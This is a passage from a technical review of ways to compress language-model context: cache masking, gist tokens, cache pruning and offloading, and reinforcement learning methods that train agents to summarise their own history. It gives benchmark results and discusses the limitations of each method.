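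Hiding blocks can also make the model write more. On one AIME24 problem, Qwen3-8B generated 31,000 tokens with MEMENTO and 10,000 without it, and answered correctly both times. MEMENTO still lowered peak memory from 1.55 GB to 1.27 GB, but the longer output made total memory use, measured as memory multiplied by tokens generated, 2.1 times as high. On another problem, MEMENTO reduced the output from 23,000 tokens to 12,000 and peak memory from 3.41 GB to 0.82 GB. On average over the eleven competitions, total memory use fell to about a third.

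The saving also depends on the model's architecture. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, 24 of the 32 layers use sliding-window attention, which already keeps only the latest 4,096 tokens, so deleting old blocks frees memory mainly in the other eight. Peak cache on AIME 2026 fell by only 9% compared with the control, and total use rose by 2% because the summaries made the output longer.

The program that hides blocks during training stores an entry for every pair of tokens, which is about a billion entries for a trace of 32,768 tokens and would be 40 billion for one of 200,000. Kontonis and colleagues expect training beyond this length to require specialised code.

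The MEMENTO paper tests only single questions in mathematics, science and programming, not dialogues or agents. An agent's tool calls would provide natural places to end a block. But agents depend on prefix caching, which the modified vLLM switches off while it hides blocks. The modified vLLM cannot yet reliably reuse a compressed cache from one turn to the next.

### Later work on agents and outdated text

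Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026), in *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, brought in-place masking to agents. Their aim was to make training cheaper by avoiding the prefill after each restart. If the context holds at most B tokens and r of them survive each compaction, a run of N tokens needs about N / (B − r) compactions, and the extra prefill is

N × r / (B − r)

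For a run of 32,000 tokens with a budget of 8,000, keeping 4,000 tokens each time the budget fills means prefilling a total of 32,000 tokens again, and keeping 7,000 raises that total to 224,000. KV-streams avoids this repeated prefilling by deleting only the entries for the discarded text and keeping the rest.

The researchers combined this with four rules for what to keep: a summary, the latest half of the context (as in Delethink), turns the model picks, and a sliding window. They trained Qwen3-4B on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. KV-streams performed as well as or better than restarts under the same rule, with 3.7 to 11.3 times less computing time. On ALFWorld, which has shorter household tasks, they used 1.2 to 3.1 times less.

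On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.5-4B solved 52.7% of the tasks with a sliding window and a retained cache, 51.5% after training with its full history, and 53.4% with restarts that kept the latest half. These differences are within the variation between evaluation runs, so keeping the cache had no measurable effect on accuracy. It did make training faster, and the version with the retained cache reached its best result in about 20 hours, compared with more than 65 for the full history. The researchers trained only one model per method on TextWorld and on software tasks, so the accuracy comparisons there are less certain than the savings in time.

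Penaloza and colleagues also question whether a model needs supervised examples to learn to use a retained cache. In their TextWorld test, a round of supervised training with randomly hidden text brought no visible improvement after reinforcement learning. In a smaller experiment, the model was told the name of a fruit and then wrote out numbers. The software then deleted the turn containing the name, and the model had to choose the right fruit from a list. Reinforcement learning alone taught it to do this reliably when it had written at least 64 tokens before the deletion. These results don't make MEMENTO's first stage unnecessary, because a MEMENTO model has to learn to mark its own blocks, whereas in KV-streams the harness decides when to compact, every 10 or 30 turns.

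Small errors in handling the cache can greatly reduce performance. Penaloza and colleagues' first version for text games performed much worse because vLLM stores finished cache entries in groups of 16 tokens and left any incomplete group until the next request. By then, the text those tokens depended on could be gone. Padding each output to a multiple of 16 tokens solved the problem.

The retained entries can also preserve information that the model should forget. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tested questions about records that later records had replaced. Masking the old records while keeping the later cache entries reduced the number of answers that quoted the old records from 297 to 148 of 373 in one model, and from 242 to 96 in another. Only recomputing the cache removed these quotations completely. Masking also made the answers longer, and some ran to the token limit while the model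 repeatedly checked the same facts. In one of the models, Qwen3.8, 48 layers keep a running state instead of a KV cache, and masking could not remove the old records from those layers. A restart has an advantage when a user corrects a fact or an agent edits a file, because the old version survives only if the summary repeats it.

*Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) goes beyond fixed rules by letting an agent edit its active cache directly while its written history stays unchanged. *AbridgeKV* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with MEMENTO, drops the written summaries and, with them, the process of scoring boundaries, summarising and judging. The model instead compresses each block of 512 tokens into gist tokens.

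## Compression into hidden states instead of text

Gist tokens let a model compress its reasoning without writing a summary. After a stretch of reasoning, the software feeds the model a special token that doesn't stand for any word. The model computes this token's keys and values while it can still attend to the whole stretch, and the software then deletes the stretch's cache entries. When generating later tokens, the model can use the deleted reasoning only through the gist token's entries.

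Unlike a MEMENTO summary, a gist token is the same input every time, so all the information it carries is in its cache entries. In a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, these entries contain 73,728 numbers per token, enough to store far more than the meaning of one word.

### A three-step example

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LightThinker++*, describe both LightThinker, which uses gist tokens, and a successor that returns to text. LightThinker splits a reasoning trace at blank lines. After each step it inserts a group of gist tokens (nine for Qwen models, seven for Llama models) and one token that tells the model to resume. For a question Q and three steps S₁ to S₃, with gist tokens G and resume tokens R, the sequence is

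Q, S₁, G₁, R₁, S₂, G₂, R₂, S₃

An attention mask determines which earlier tokens each part can use. Tokens can also attend to earlier tokens in their own part.

| Part of the sequence | Can attend to | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| S₁ | Q | Nothing |
| G₁ | Q, S₁ | Nothing |
| R₁, S₂ | Q, G₁, R₁ | S₁ |
| G₂ | Q, G₁, R₁, S₂ | S₁ |
| R₂, S₃ | Q, G₁, R₁, G₂, R₂ | S₁, S₂ |

If the question has 100 tokens and each step has 60, an ordinary model attends to 280 tokens at the end of the third step. With nine gist tokens per step, LightThinker attends to 180, and each further step leaves only ten more tokens in the context.

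During training, the whole sequence stays in memory and the mask hides the finished steps, so the model can process all the steps in parallel. During inference, the software deletes the finished steps' cache entries.

Zhu and colleagues trained two reasoning models on about 17,000 traces and averaged the results over four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, science and mixed reasoning. They compared LightThinker with H2O, a training-free method that deletes the tokens with the least accumulated attention. Peak context is the largest number of tokens in the context at any moment.

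| Method | Qwen 7B, accuracy | Peak context | Hours | Llama 8B, accuracy | Peak context | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 62.9 | 4,336 | 13.7 | 71.3 | 3,571 | 10.4 |
| LightThinker, split at blank lines | 62.8 | 1,289 | 10.2 | 66.9 | 1,055 | 10.3 |
| LightThinker, split every six tokens | 58.9 | 1,838 | 10.6 | 63.1 | 1,826 | 11.0 |
| H2O | 61.1 | 972 | 20.6 | 66.8 | 984 | 17.8 |

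The Qwen model lost almost no accuracy, but the Llama model lost more than four points. The number of earlier tokens the models attended to, summed over the whole run, fell by a factor of 4.5 for Qwen and 3.9 for Llama. Splitting every six tokens worked worse, probably because many cuts fell in the middle of a thought. H2O was slow because it rescores tokens at every step.

Compression into hidden states handles numbers poorly. In one school mathematics problem, the model needed to retain 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000. After the second compression it had lost the 8,000, and it gave a wrong final answer even though it had already worked out the right one. Zhu and colleagues report that such failures are common on the benchmark containing this problem.

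### Training through the cache

Developers train neural networks by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusting the weights to reduce it. This works for gist tokens because their cache entries are continuous. If L is the error in predicting the later text, g a gist token's cache entry and θ a weight, then the effect that passes through the gist token is

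∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂g × ∂g/∂θ

The first factor describes how the entry should change to make the later text easier to predict, and the second describes how the weight affects the entry, so nobody has to specify what a good gist token contains.

The second factor has no counterpart for the words of a summary, because a small change in a weight doesn't change a word gradually. It usually leaves the word the same and occasionally replaces it with another. Developers therefore have to supply example summaries or reward good outcomes (see the section on reinforcement learning). MEMENTO combines the two kinds of learning. The model learns its wording from examples, but in the second training stage the error in later text also changes how the model computes the summary's cache entries.

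*Breadcrumbs Reasoning* (Monea, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to train compression alongside reasoning. Its method inserts one gist token, called a beacon, after every c tokens, then deletes those tokens' cache entries. With c = 16, the reasoning cache is about a sixteenth of its usual size.

Reinforcement learning alone would probably fail here, because an untrained model performs so badly with most of its cache missing that it would rarely earn a reward. The researchers therefore trained an uncompressed teacher with reinforcement learning and, at the same time, trained a compressing student to imitate it. The student reads the teacher's traces with the old tokens hidden. At each position, its error is

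error = Σₖ p(k) × log [p(k) / q(k)]

Here p(k) is the probability that the teacher gives to token k as the next token, and q(k) is the student's. The error is zero when p(k) and q(k) are equal for every token. The student reuses traces that the teacher has to generate anyway, so training takes little extra compute.

The table shows the percentage of problems that Phi-4-mini solved within 1,000 tokens. The model has to find a calculation that reaches a target number in Countdown, solve a system of linear equations in LinSys, and find a path through a graph in StarGraph. The last column shows the best result among four methods that delete cache entries without training.

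| Task | Teacher, full cache | Beacons, c = 2 | Beacons, c = 8 | Beacons, c = 32 | Best untrained method at the same size as c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 63.3 | 59.0 | 57.4 | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| LinSys | 89.5 | 64.1 | 35.2 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| StarGraph | 84.8 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 45.3 |

On two tasks, compressing 32 tokens into one reduced accuracy only slightly more than compressing two tokens into one. Countdown consists of largely independent guesses, so the model mainly has to remember what it has tried. In LinSys, each step uses exact values from earlier steps. A language model classified most of the wrong answers as arithmetic errors and few as forgotten information. Monea and colleagues suggest that numbers may be hard to compress, or that compression disrupts the model's calculations.

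A second comparison gave the models the same memory instead of the same length. With room for 1,000 cache entries, a compressing model could write up to 32,000 tokens. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that could use any of the compression ratios scored 98.0% on StarGraph at c = 8, compared with the teacher's 90.2%. The compressing models took up to about twice as long as the teacher. On LinSys, the longer traces hardly helped.

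### Deleting entries by score

Cache pruning deletes the cache entries that seem least useful, without changing the model's weights. Older pruning methods, such as SnapKV, keep the tokens that recent text attends to most. Cai, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *R-KV* that this works badly for reasoning models because repeated text attends strongly to earlier copies of itself. In one trace, the model wrote thirteen times that three students were leaving early, and SnapKV filled much of the cache with these repetitions.

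R-KV prunes the cache after every 128 new tokens. It always keeps the last eight, and gives each of the others a score:

score = λ × importance − (1 − λ) × redundancy

Importance is the average attention a token receives from the last eight tokens. Redundancy is the average similarity between the token's key and the other keys. The most recent copies of a repeated passage receive little of the penalty, so that at least one is kept. Cai and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and kept the highest-scoring tokens.

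The table shows accuracy on AIME24 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its traces average about 15,500 tokens, and it scores 49.8% with its full cache.

| Cache entries kept | R-KV | SnapKV |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 29.5 | 4.5 |
| 1,024 | 45.3 | 15.7 |
| 1,536 | 51.6 | 26.0 |
| 3,072 | 53.1 | 41.9 |

R-KV matched the full cache's accuracy with about a tenth of its entries, but its accuracy collapsed when the cache became very small. This limits what the comparison with beacons shows, because that comparison left out R-KV and gave the untrained methods it tested only about 125 entries at c = 8. Trained compression has its clearest advantage when the cache is that small.

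Pruning mainly helps when a chip serves many requests at once. On traces of 16,000 tokens, R-KV kept a tenth of the cache, which let one chip handle 271 simultaneous requests instead of 30 and raised throughput 6.6-fold. For a single request, a fixed cache of 1,024 entries raised speed by only 17%.

*ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem et al., 2025) scores whole segments instead of single tokens. Every 128 tokens, it measures how many attention weights are close to zero and uses this to classify the new segment as reasoning, execution (such as calculations or code) or transition (expressions of doubt or changes of direction). It then quantises the entries, storing each number in 4 bits for reasoning and execution and 2 bits for transitions, instead of the usual 16.

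ThinKV also deletes tokens at each transition, because earlier segments influence the model less after it changes direction. It first cuts an earlier segment to 64 tokens, then to 32, 16, 8 and finally 4 at further transitions. To choose which tokens to keep, it groups similar keys and keeps one token from each group. When Ramachandran and colleagues deleted segments completely, the model lost track of what it had tried and repeated itself endlessly.

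With 1,024 cache entries, QwQ-32B scored 70.3% on AIME, compared with 73.3% with the full cache. On LiveCodeBench, its score fell from 55.5% to 50.5%. A smaller Qwen model lost two to three points. For a 32,000-token output from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the cache took up about 2.5% of its usual memory. Quantisation without deletion saved much less memory than expected because it made traces up to 5.1 times as long.

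ThinKV produced 3.6 times as many tokens per second as the faster of two versions of R-KV. Part of this gain comes from writing new entries into the gaps that deleted ones leave, which avoids moving the rest of the cache. However, the R-KV versions in this test deleted entries at 83% of steps, whereas R-KV is designed to delete them only every 128 tokens, so the real difference is probably smaller.

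Newer methods refine the scoring. *RoCoKV* (2026) also uses the model's uncertainty about its next token and adjusts how much it prunes. It describes another method, ForesightKV, which uses supervised and reinforcement learning to learn which entries to delete.

### Letting the model choose what to delete

An attention score reflects what the model needs now, but an agent may need an old tool result again much later. *SideQuest* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a trip around a conference. Once the agent has opened the page with the conference dates, it no longer needs the search results that led there. It can ignore the page while it looks up public holidays, but it needs the page again to cite it in the final answer.

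In SideQuest, the model itself decides which tool results to delete. At regular intervals, the software starts a second thread that shares the agent's cache and adds a phrase that switches the model to memory management. The model reasons about each tool result and lists the ones to delete while the main thread continues. The software deletes the listed results after the current turn and discards the second thread's reasoning, so the reasoning takes up no space in the agent's context.

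Kariyappa and Suh trained GPT-OSS-20B to delete stale tool results, using only 215 successful web-research runs. Because the runs were already complete, a program could find the last reference to each tool result and mark the result as stale from then on. A larger model wrote explanations for these deletions. The training also kept the model's ordinary answers close to those of the original model to preserve its other abilities.

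SideQuest reduced peak context by 56–65%. Accuracy fell by up to 2% on FRAMES, the benchmark that supplied the training tasks, and by 5% on BrowseComp. R-KV, SnapKV and H2O lost far more accuracy at similar sizes and often produced text that the harness couldn't parse. In a test on one H100, SideQuest cut total running time from 2,356 to 1,489 seconds.

These results suggest that judging what to delete works better than relying on scores for web research, where whole documents become useless at once. They don't show whether the same is true for mathematics, because SideQuest deletes only tool results and keeps the model's reasoning.

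### Keeping the full text within reach

Gist tokens and pruning permanently discard detail. *ZoomR* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps it by moving the full cache from the graphics chip to the computer's main memory, which is larger but slower to reach. Its models are trained to write a short summary after each paragraph of reasoning, and the summaries serve as an index to the full cache entries.

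ZoomR averages the keys of each summary's tokens. At the end of a sentence, every attention head compares its current query with these averages and votes for the best matches. ZoomR loads the full paragraphs behind the summaries with the most votes. Summaries with fewer votes stay in short form, and those with none stay off the chip. The prompt and the latest tokens are always available.

Suppose a 200-token prompt is followed by a trace of 100 paragraphs, each 150 tokens long with a 30-token summary. If ZoomR loads five full paragraphs, the other 95 summaries and the latest 500 tokens, the chip holds 4,300 entries instead of 18,200. Most of those 4,300 entries belong to summaries, so the saving depends on keeping the summaries short.

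Yang and colleagues report that ZoomR cuts the chip's memory use more than fourfold. Averaged over GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, a Llama model scored 51.0% with ZoomR, 54.8% with its full cache and 43.3% with H2O. A Qwen model scored 51.3%, 57.2% and 45.1%, respectively. Keeping the full entries recovers much of the accuracy lost to pruning, but the computer still has to store them all and move them back and forth.

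LightThinker++ stores the model's steps as text and lets the model directly control which ones it sees in full. When the model finishes a step, it issues a "commit" command with the full reasoning and a summary, and the harness shows only the summary. An "expand" command brings back the full text of a chosen step, and "fold" hides it again. Zhu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 solve problems in this setup and kept only correct runs that used all three commands sensibly.

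With short limits on each round of reasoning, the Qwen model scored 60.0% on the same four benchmarks as LightThinker, compared with 59.6% for ordinary reasoning, and its peak context fell from 3,120 tokens to 940. Accuracy dropped to 53.6% in a version that could only commit and couldn't go back. Commands to expand or fold made up 5.8% of memory actions on general-knowledge questions and 21.5% on harder science questions.

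LightThinker++ also worked for web research. With it, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 44.0% on xBench-DeepSearch, compared with 38.3% for an agent with ordinary training. Its context stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens even after 80 rounds, while the ordinary agent's reached about 100,000 within 60 rounds. The researchers report a threefold gain on hard questions, from 6.8% to 20.9%. However, they defined hard questions as those the ordinary agent had answered correctly at most once in three attempts, which guarantees that agent a low score and exaggerates the gain.

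Zhu and colleagues also trained gist tokens on the traces they had made for LightThinker++. The Qwen model then averaged 52–53%, compared with 57.0% for text summaries that it couldn't expand and 62.5% for the full system. They suggest that the steps in these traces contain more essential details, too many for a fixed number of gist tokens to hold. The original LightThinker scored 62.8% with wordier traces, so the lower score reflects a poor match between gist tokens and dense reasoning more than a general failure of gist tokens.

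### Why text remains common

Compression into hidden states is easier to train, but most deployed agents still compress their history into text, probably for practical reasons. A harness that uses a commercial model through an API can send it a written summary but usually can't edit the provider's cache. Cache entries also work only with the model that produced them, whereas another model can read a summary, as SumOne's results with several agents show.

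Serving software is another obstacle. According to its paper, R-KV doesn't yet fit well with paged attention, a common way of storing the cache in small blocks. Without built-in support, the software may have to copy the remaining entries to new memory, which can cancel part of the speedup. MEMENTO needed a modified vLLM for a similar reason. Kontonis and colleagues also list loss of readability as a limitation of gist tokens.

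Text also suits work that depends on exact details. A summary can copy a file name, a formula or a number character by character, and a program can check the copy. The results on LinSys and the lost number in LightThinker suggest that gist tokens are least reliable for such details, which coding agents often need.

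## Training summaries with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to summarise without example summaries, using only a score for the finished task. But one score covers many choices. Suppose a coding agent compacts its history once while fixing a bug, and the final tests fail. The summary may have left out an important error message, or it may have been good and the agent edited the wrong file afterwards. The score is the same in both cases. Working out which choices deserve credit or blame for the score is called credit assignment.

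### Group-relative policy optimisation

Many of these methods use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage, as *SuffiCE* defines it, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities.

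All tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so training makes even an excellent summary less likely if the attempt failed. Such errors partly cancel out over thousands of attempts, since good summaries lead to success more often, but learning is slow and noisy. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

### Rewarding only the final result

*Beyond the Context Window* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SUPO, which applies this method to agents that summarise their own history. Each compaction splits an attempt into segments. The model that performs the task also writes the summaries, and training assigns the attempt's advantage to every segment, including the summary tokens. By contrast, Wu and colleagues trained the agent in ReSum to continue from summaries but left the summariser unchanged.

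Lu and colleagues report that their method had higher success rates than the baselines on function-calling and search tasks, with the same or a shorter context length. On hard search tasks, results improved further when they allowed more rounds of summarising than in training.

*CompactionRL* measured how much summaries affect performance by running GLM-4.7-Flash on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 49.0% of the tasks with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B, 50.5% with its own and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B. The runs averaged only about one compaction each, yet the choice of summary writer changed the solve rate by up to 6.5 points.

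CompactionRL trains one model to act and summarise, using only the final result as the reward. It replaces GRPO with PPO, an older algorithm in which a second model, the critic, estimates the expected reward at each point in a run. The advantage then depends on whether the run turns out better or worse than the critic's estimate. PPO needs only one run per task, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest run in a group. Compaction would lengthen that wait, because some runs compact several times and others never do.

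Two further changes deal with the segments. Training averages over tokens instead of segments, since otherwise a short summary would count as much as a long stretch of work. It also reduces the credit for early segments. Without this correction, the reward would appear at the end of every segment, as if the first summary had come just before the final success. The corrected advantage is

Â = λᴺ × A

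Here A is the advantage computed within the segment, N is the number of tokens the model generates after that segment, and λ is slightly below 1. If λ is 1 − 1/30,000 and 30,000 tokens follow, the segment keeps about 37% of its credit.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with compaction switched on during every test.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
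|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summary tokens left out | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain came from practice at working with summaries, and training the summary tokens as well added only 1.5 to 1.9 points. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the gain depended on training those tokens. Reinforcement learning without compaction made the smaller model slightly worse at working with compaction.

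Training also made the summaries longer and more detailed, whereas they became shorter when training left out the summary tokens. Claude Opus 5, acting as a judge, gave CompactionRL's summaries an average of 3.52 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for those of a model trained without compaction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.42, so the improvement may be small.

CompactionRL also outperformed training with a larger context window. GLM-4.5-Air solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks when trained and tested with a window of 160,000 tokens and no compaction, compared with 66.4% for the CompactionRL model at 80,000 tokens with compaction. But the CompactionRL model solved only 61.8% with the larger window and no compaction. Much of what it learned therefore helps only when it works from summaries.

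The researchers also trained GLM-4.5-Air with their own version of SUPO, using the same tasks and about as many generated tokens. The resulting model scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on Terminal-Bench, 4.6 and 4.9 points below CompactionRL. They credit the critic for CompactionRL's lead. However, *SuffiCE* compared adaptations of both methods on two small models and three benchmarks, and the version with a critic did better in three of the six comparisons while the GRPO version did better in the other three. The difference may come from the much longer coding runs in the CompactionRL experiments. Removing the averaging over tokens also lowered CompactionRL's score on SWE-bench to 60.0%, so implementation details can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

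### Cursor's self-summarisation

*Training Composer for longer horizons* (Cassano and Rush, March 2026) describes a similar method from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor's Composer model works until its context reaches a fixed length. The harness then prompts the model for a summary, and the model can reason about what to keep before writing it. The new context contains the summary and information such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. The final reward applies to every token the model generates along the way.

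Cassano and Rush compared Composer's self-summarisation with a carefully tuned summary prompt. The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long and listed nearly a dozen kinds of content to preserve, and the compacted contexts it produced averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. They report that self-summarisation halved the error caused by compaction, relative to the tuned prompt, on hard software tasks with compaction at either 40,000 or 80,000 tokens. It used a fifth of the tokens and could reuse the KV cache.

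These figures come from the company and from CursorBench, an internal benchmark based on its engineers' coding sessions. The comparison shows that a trained model can learn what to keep without detailed instructions, but not how much of the improvement comes from better summaries and how much from practice at continuing from them. In one case, an early version of the model worked for 170 turns to get the game Doom running on a simulated processor, and it reduced more than 100,000 tokens to a summary of about 1,000 that listed fixed errors, file paths and the remaining crash.

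Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that, unlike the standard one, doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every attempt at a task is equally correct, the rewards differ only because of small differences in behaviour, and dividing by such a small standard deviation would greatly exaggerate those differences.

### Comparing behaviour with and without the summary

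Several methods add a signal that evaluates each summary separately. RECAP and SuffiCE, like CoMem, test whether the agent would act the same way with the summary as with the original history.

Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, let the agent continue from its summary. For each token it then writes, the training program calculates the probabilities of all possible next tokens twice, once with the summary in the context and once with the history it replaced. The distortion caused by the summary is

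D = Σⱼ Σₖ pⱼ(k) × log [pⱼ(k) / qⱼ(k)]

The index j runs over the tokens the agent writes before the next compaction or the end of the task. pⱼ(k) is the probability of token k at position j given the summary, and qⱼ(k) is its probability given the original history. The summary's extra reward is −D, which all its tokens share.

RECAP also trains the agent's actions after the compaction. Each token the agent writes gets an extra advantage of log (q / p), where q is the token's probability given the original history and p is its probability given the summary. The extra advantage is positive if the original history makes the token more likely than the summary does. This teaches the agent to act with only the summary as it would have with the original history. RECAP adds both signals to the usual advantage from the final result and needs no extra attempts.

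Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with a context budget of 32,000 tokens and tested each signal separately.

| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| Plus the reward for summaries | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| Plus the training of later actions | 60.3 | 47.1 |
| Plus both (RECAP) | 62.8 | 51.1 |

Rewarding summaries alone had little effect and slightly lowered the score on web research. Rewarding summaries while also training later actions raised both scores by more than four points. A summary's usefulness therefore seems to depend partly on whether the agent has learned to use it.

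*SuffiCE* collects its comparison before the summary takes effect. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary but keeps working with the full history for three more turns. The program then calculates how likely those same actions would have been with the summary:

R = average log-probability of the actions with the summary − average log-probability with the full history

If the summary lacks the name of an object the agent is about to pick up, that action becomes much less likely and R is strongly negative. A copy of the entire history would score zero, nearly always the best possible score, so SuffiCE penalises summaries longer than 512 tokens, with the penalty reaching its maximum at 1,024. After the three turns, the summary replaces the older history, and those turns stay in the context word for word.

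The program compares R across all summaries from the same group of attempts. The model can therefore learn to summarise even when every attempt fails, which helps early in training. Each training step took only 5.7% longer than with GRPO and compaction alone.

RECAP mainly penalises summaries that lead to actions the agent wouldn't have taken with its full history, such as repeating a failed search. SuffiCE mainly penalises summaries that make the agent's next sensible actions less likely. SuffiCE's reward covers only three turns, so a detail the agent first needs much later gets credit only through the final result. Both methods treat the agent's behaviour with the full history as correct. If the history led the agent to a false conclusion, a summary that preserves that conclusion scores well.

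### Using citations to assign credit

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use summaries to decide which earlier actions deserve credit. The model writes each summary with citations to the turns that provided important evidence. For a cited turn t, the training program multiplies the attempt's advantage A by a weight:

Aₜ = wₜ × A

If credit depended only on citations, a model could exploit this by citing every turn. The program therefore also checks whether other attempts at the same question cite similar turns, such as searches that found many of the same documents. A cited turn in a successful attempt normally gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar turn, and no extra credit if any failed attempt cites one. A cited turn in a failed attempt gets an extra penalty if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones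 cite a similar turn. All other turns in failed attempts keep a weight of 1.

This mainly improves the credit for searches and other actions. The program doesn't score summary quality, although summaries in successful attempts also get extra credit.

The comparison between attempts had a large effect on scores. On BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B scored 40.6% with the full method and 28.9% when every cited turn in a successful attempt got the same extra credit. Without the penalty for repeated failures, it scored 26.5%, searched excessively and often failed to settle on an answer. Replacing the model's chosen citations with random ones lowered the score to 32.5%.

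### Learning from short stretches of reasoning

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* applies a similar comparison to pure reasoning. It trains a separate summariser and leaves the reasoning model unchanged. The method doesn't need correct answers, even during training.

The reasoning model first works on a problem for 4,096 tokens and then writes eight sample continuations of up to 1,024 tokens. The summariser condenses the first part of the reasoning, and the last 128 tokens stay as they are. For every token in a continuation, the program calculates

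Δ = log p(token | summary and last 128 tokens) − log p(token | full reasoning)

A simple average of Δ would reward the summariser for copying the end of the reasoning, because the next few words depend mostly on the last few. The program therefore gives a token more weight if it is hard to predict from the end of the reasoning alone but easy to predict from the full reasoning. It also ignores positive values of Δ, so a gain on one token can't make up for a loss on another. The resulting reward is called Delta-KL. The program also penalises summaries that reach their length limit.

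Using short stretches avoids a weakness of treating the model's behaviour with the full history as correct. The model still reasons well at 4,096 tokens, so its behaviour there is a better standard than its behaviour at the end of a long trace.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct when it could write 32,000 tokens of reasoning. The mathematics set contains 220 competition problems. Zebra consists of logic puzzles, Sokoban requires pushing boxes to target squares, and Futoshiki requires filling a grid with numbers.

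| Method | Mathematics | Zebra | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken reasoning | 40.4 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 45.2 |
| Untrained summariser | 45.0 | 51.5 | 34.0 | 34.2 |
| Summariser trained with Delta-KL | 46.5 | 54.6 | 41.6 | 46.1 |

Training helped most where untrained summaries hurt performance. On mathematics it added only 1.5 points, and this gain disappeared at 128,000 tokens, perhaps because the model had enough room to work out lost results again. At that length, the trained summariser was still ahead by 6.6 points on Sokoban and 9.4 on Futoshiki.

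On AIME problems from 2024 to 2026, training a smaller summariser with the full reward raised accuracy from 55.3% to 59.3%. Training it with only the length penalty lowered accuracy to 48.1%, so shorter summaries alone don't explain the gain. The researchers excluded methods trained on correct answers from their comparison, so the experiments don't show whether Delta-KL works better than a reward for the final answer.

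### What the gains depend on

The next table compares the agent methods with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result. WebShop tests online shopping, SciWorld tests simple science experiments in a text world, and GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch test web research.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Final result only, no compaction | Final result only, with compaction | With the added signal |
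|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Qwen3.5-4B | BrowseComp-Plus | 63.8 | 58.2 | 62.8 |
| RECAP | Qwen3.5-4B | SWE-bench Verified | 55.5 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
| SuffiCE | Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | 78.1 | 81.0 | 87.6 |
| SuffiCE | Qwen3-4B | WebShop | 82.9 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
| SuffiCE | Qwen3-4B | SciWorld | 65.5 | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| SuffiCE | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 90.7 | 94.3 | 97.1 |
| SuffiCE | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 84.0 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
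| SuffiCE | Qwen2.5-7B | SciWorld | 74.9 | 81.5 | 85.1 |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.7 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Self-Credit | Qwen3-32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3 | 36.9 | 47.0 |
| Self-Credit | Gemma4-E4B | GAIA | 34.3 | 27.2 | 39.2 |
| Self-Credit | Gemma4-E4B | xBench-DeepSearch | 11.3 | 6.3 | 16.7 |

The added signals helped in every row, though the context budget affects how to interpret the comparison. RECAP's runs without compaction still scored higher than its compacted runs, but they had a window of 128,000 tokens, four times the compacted runs' budget. In SuffiCE's experiments, runs without compaction ended when they reached the budget, so compaction had the extra benefit of letting the agent continue. RECAP's lead over ordinary training was largest with a budget of 16,000 tokens, where the agent had to compact most often.

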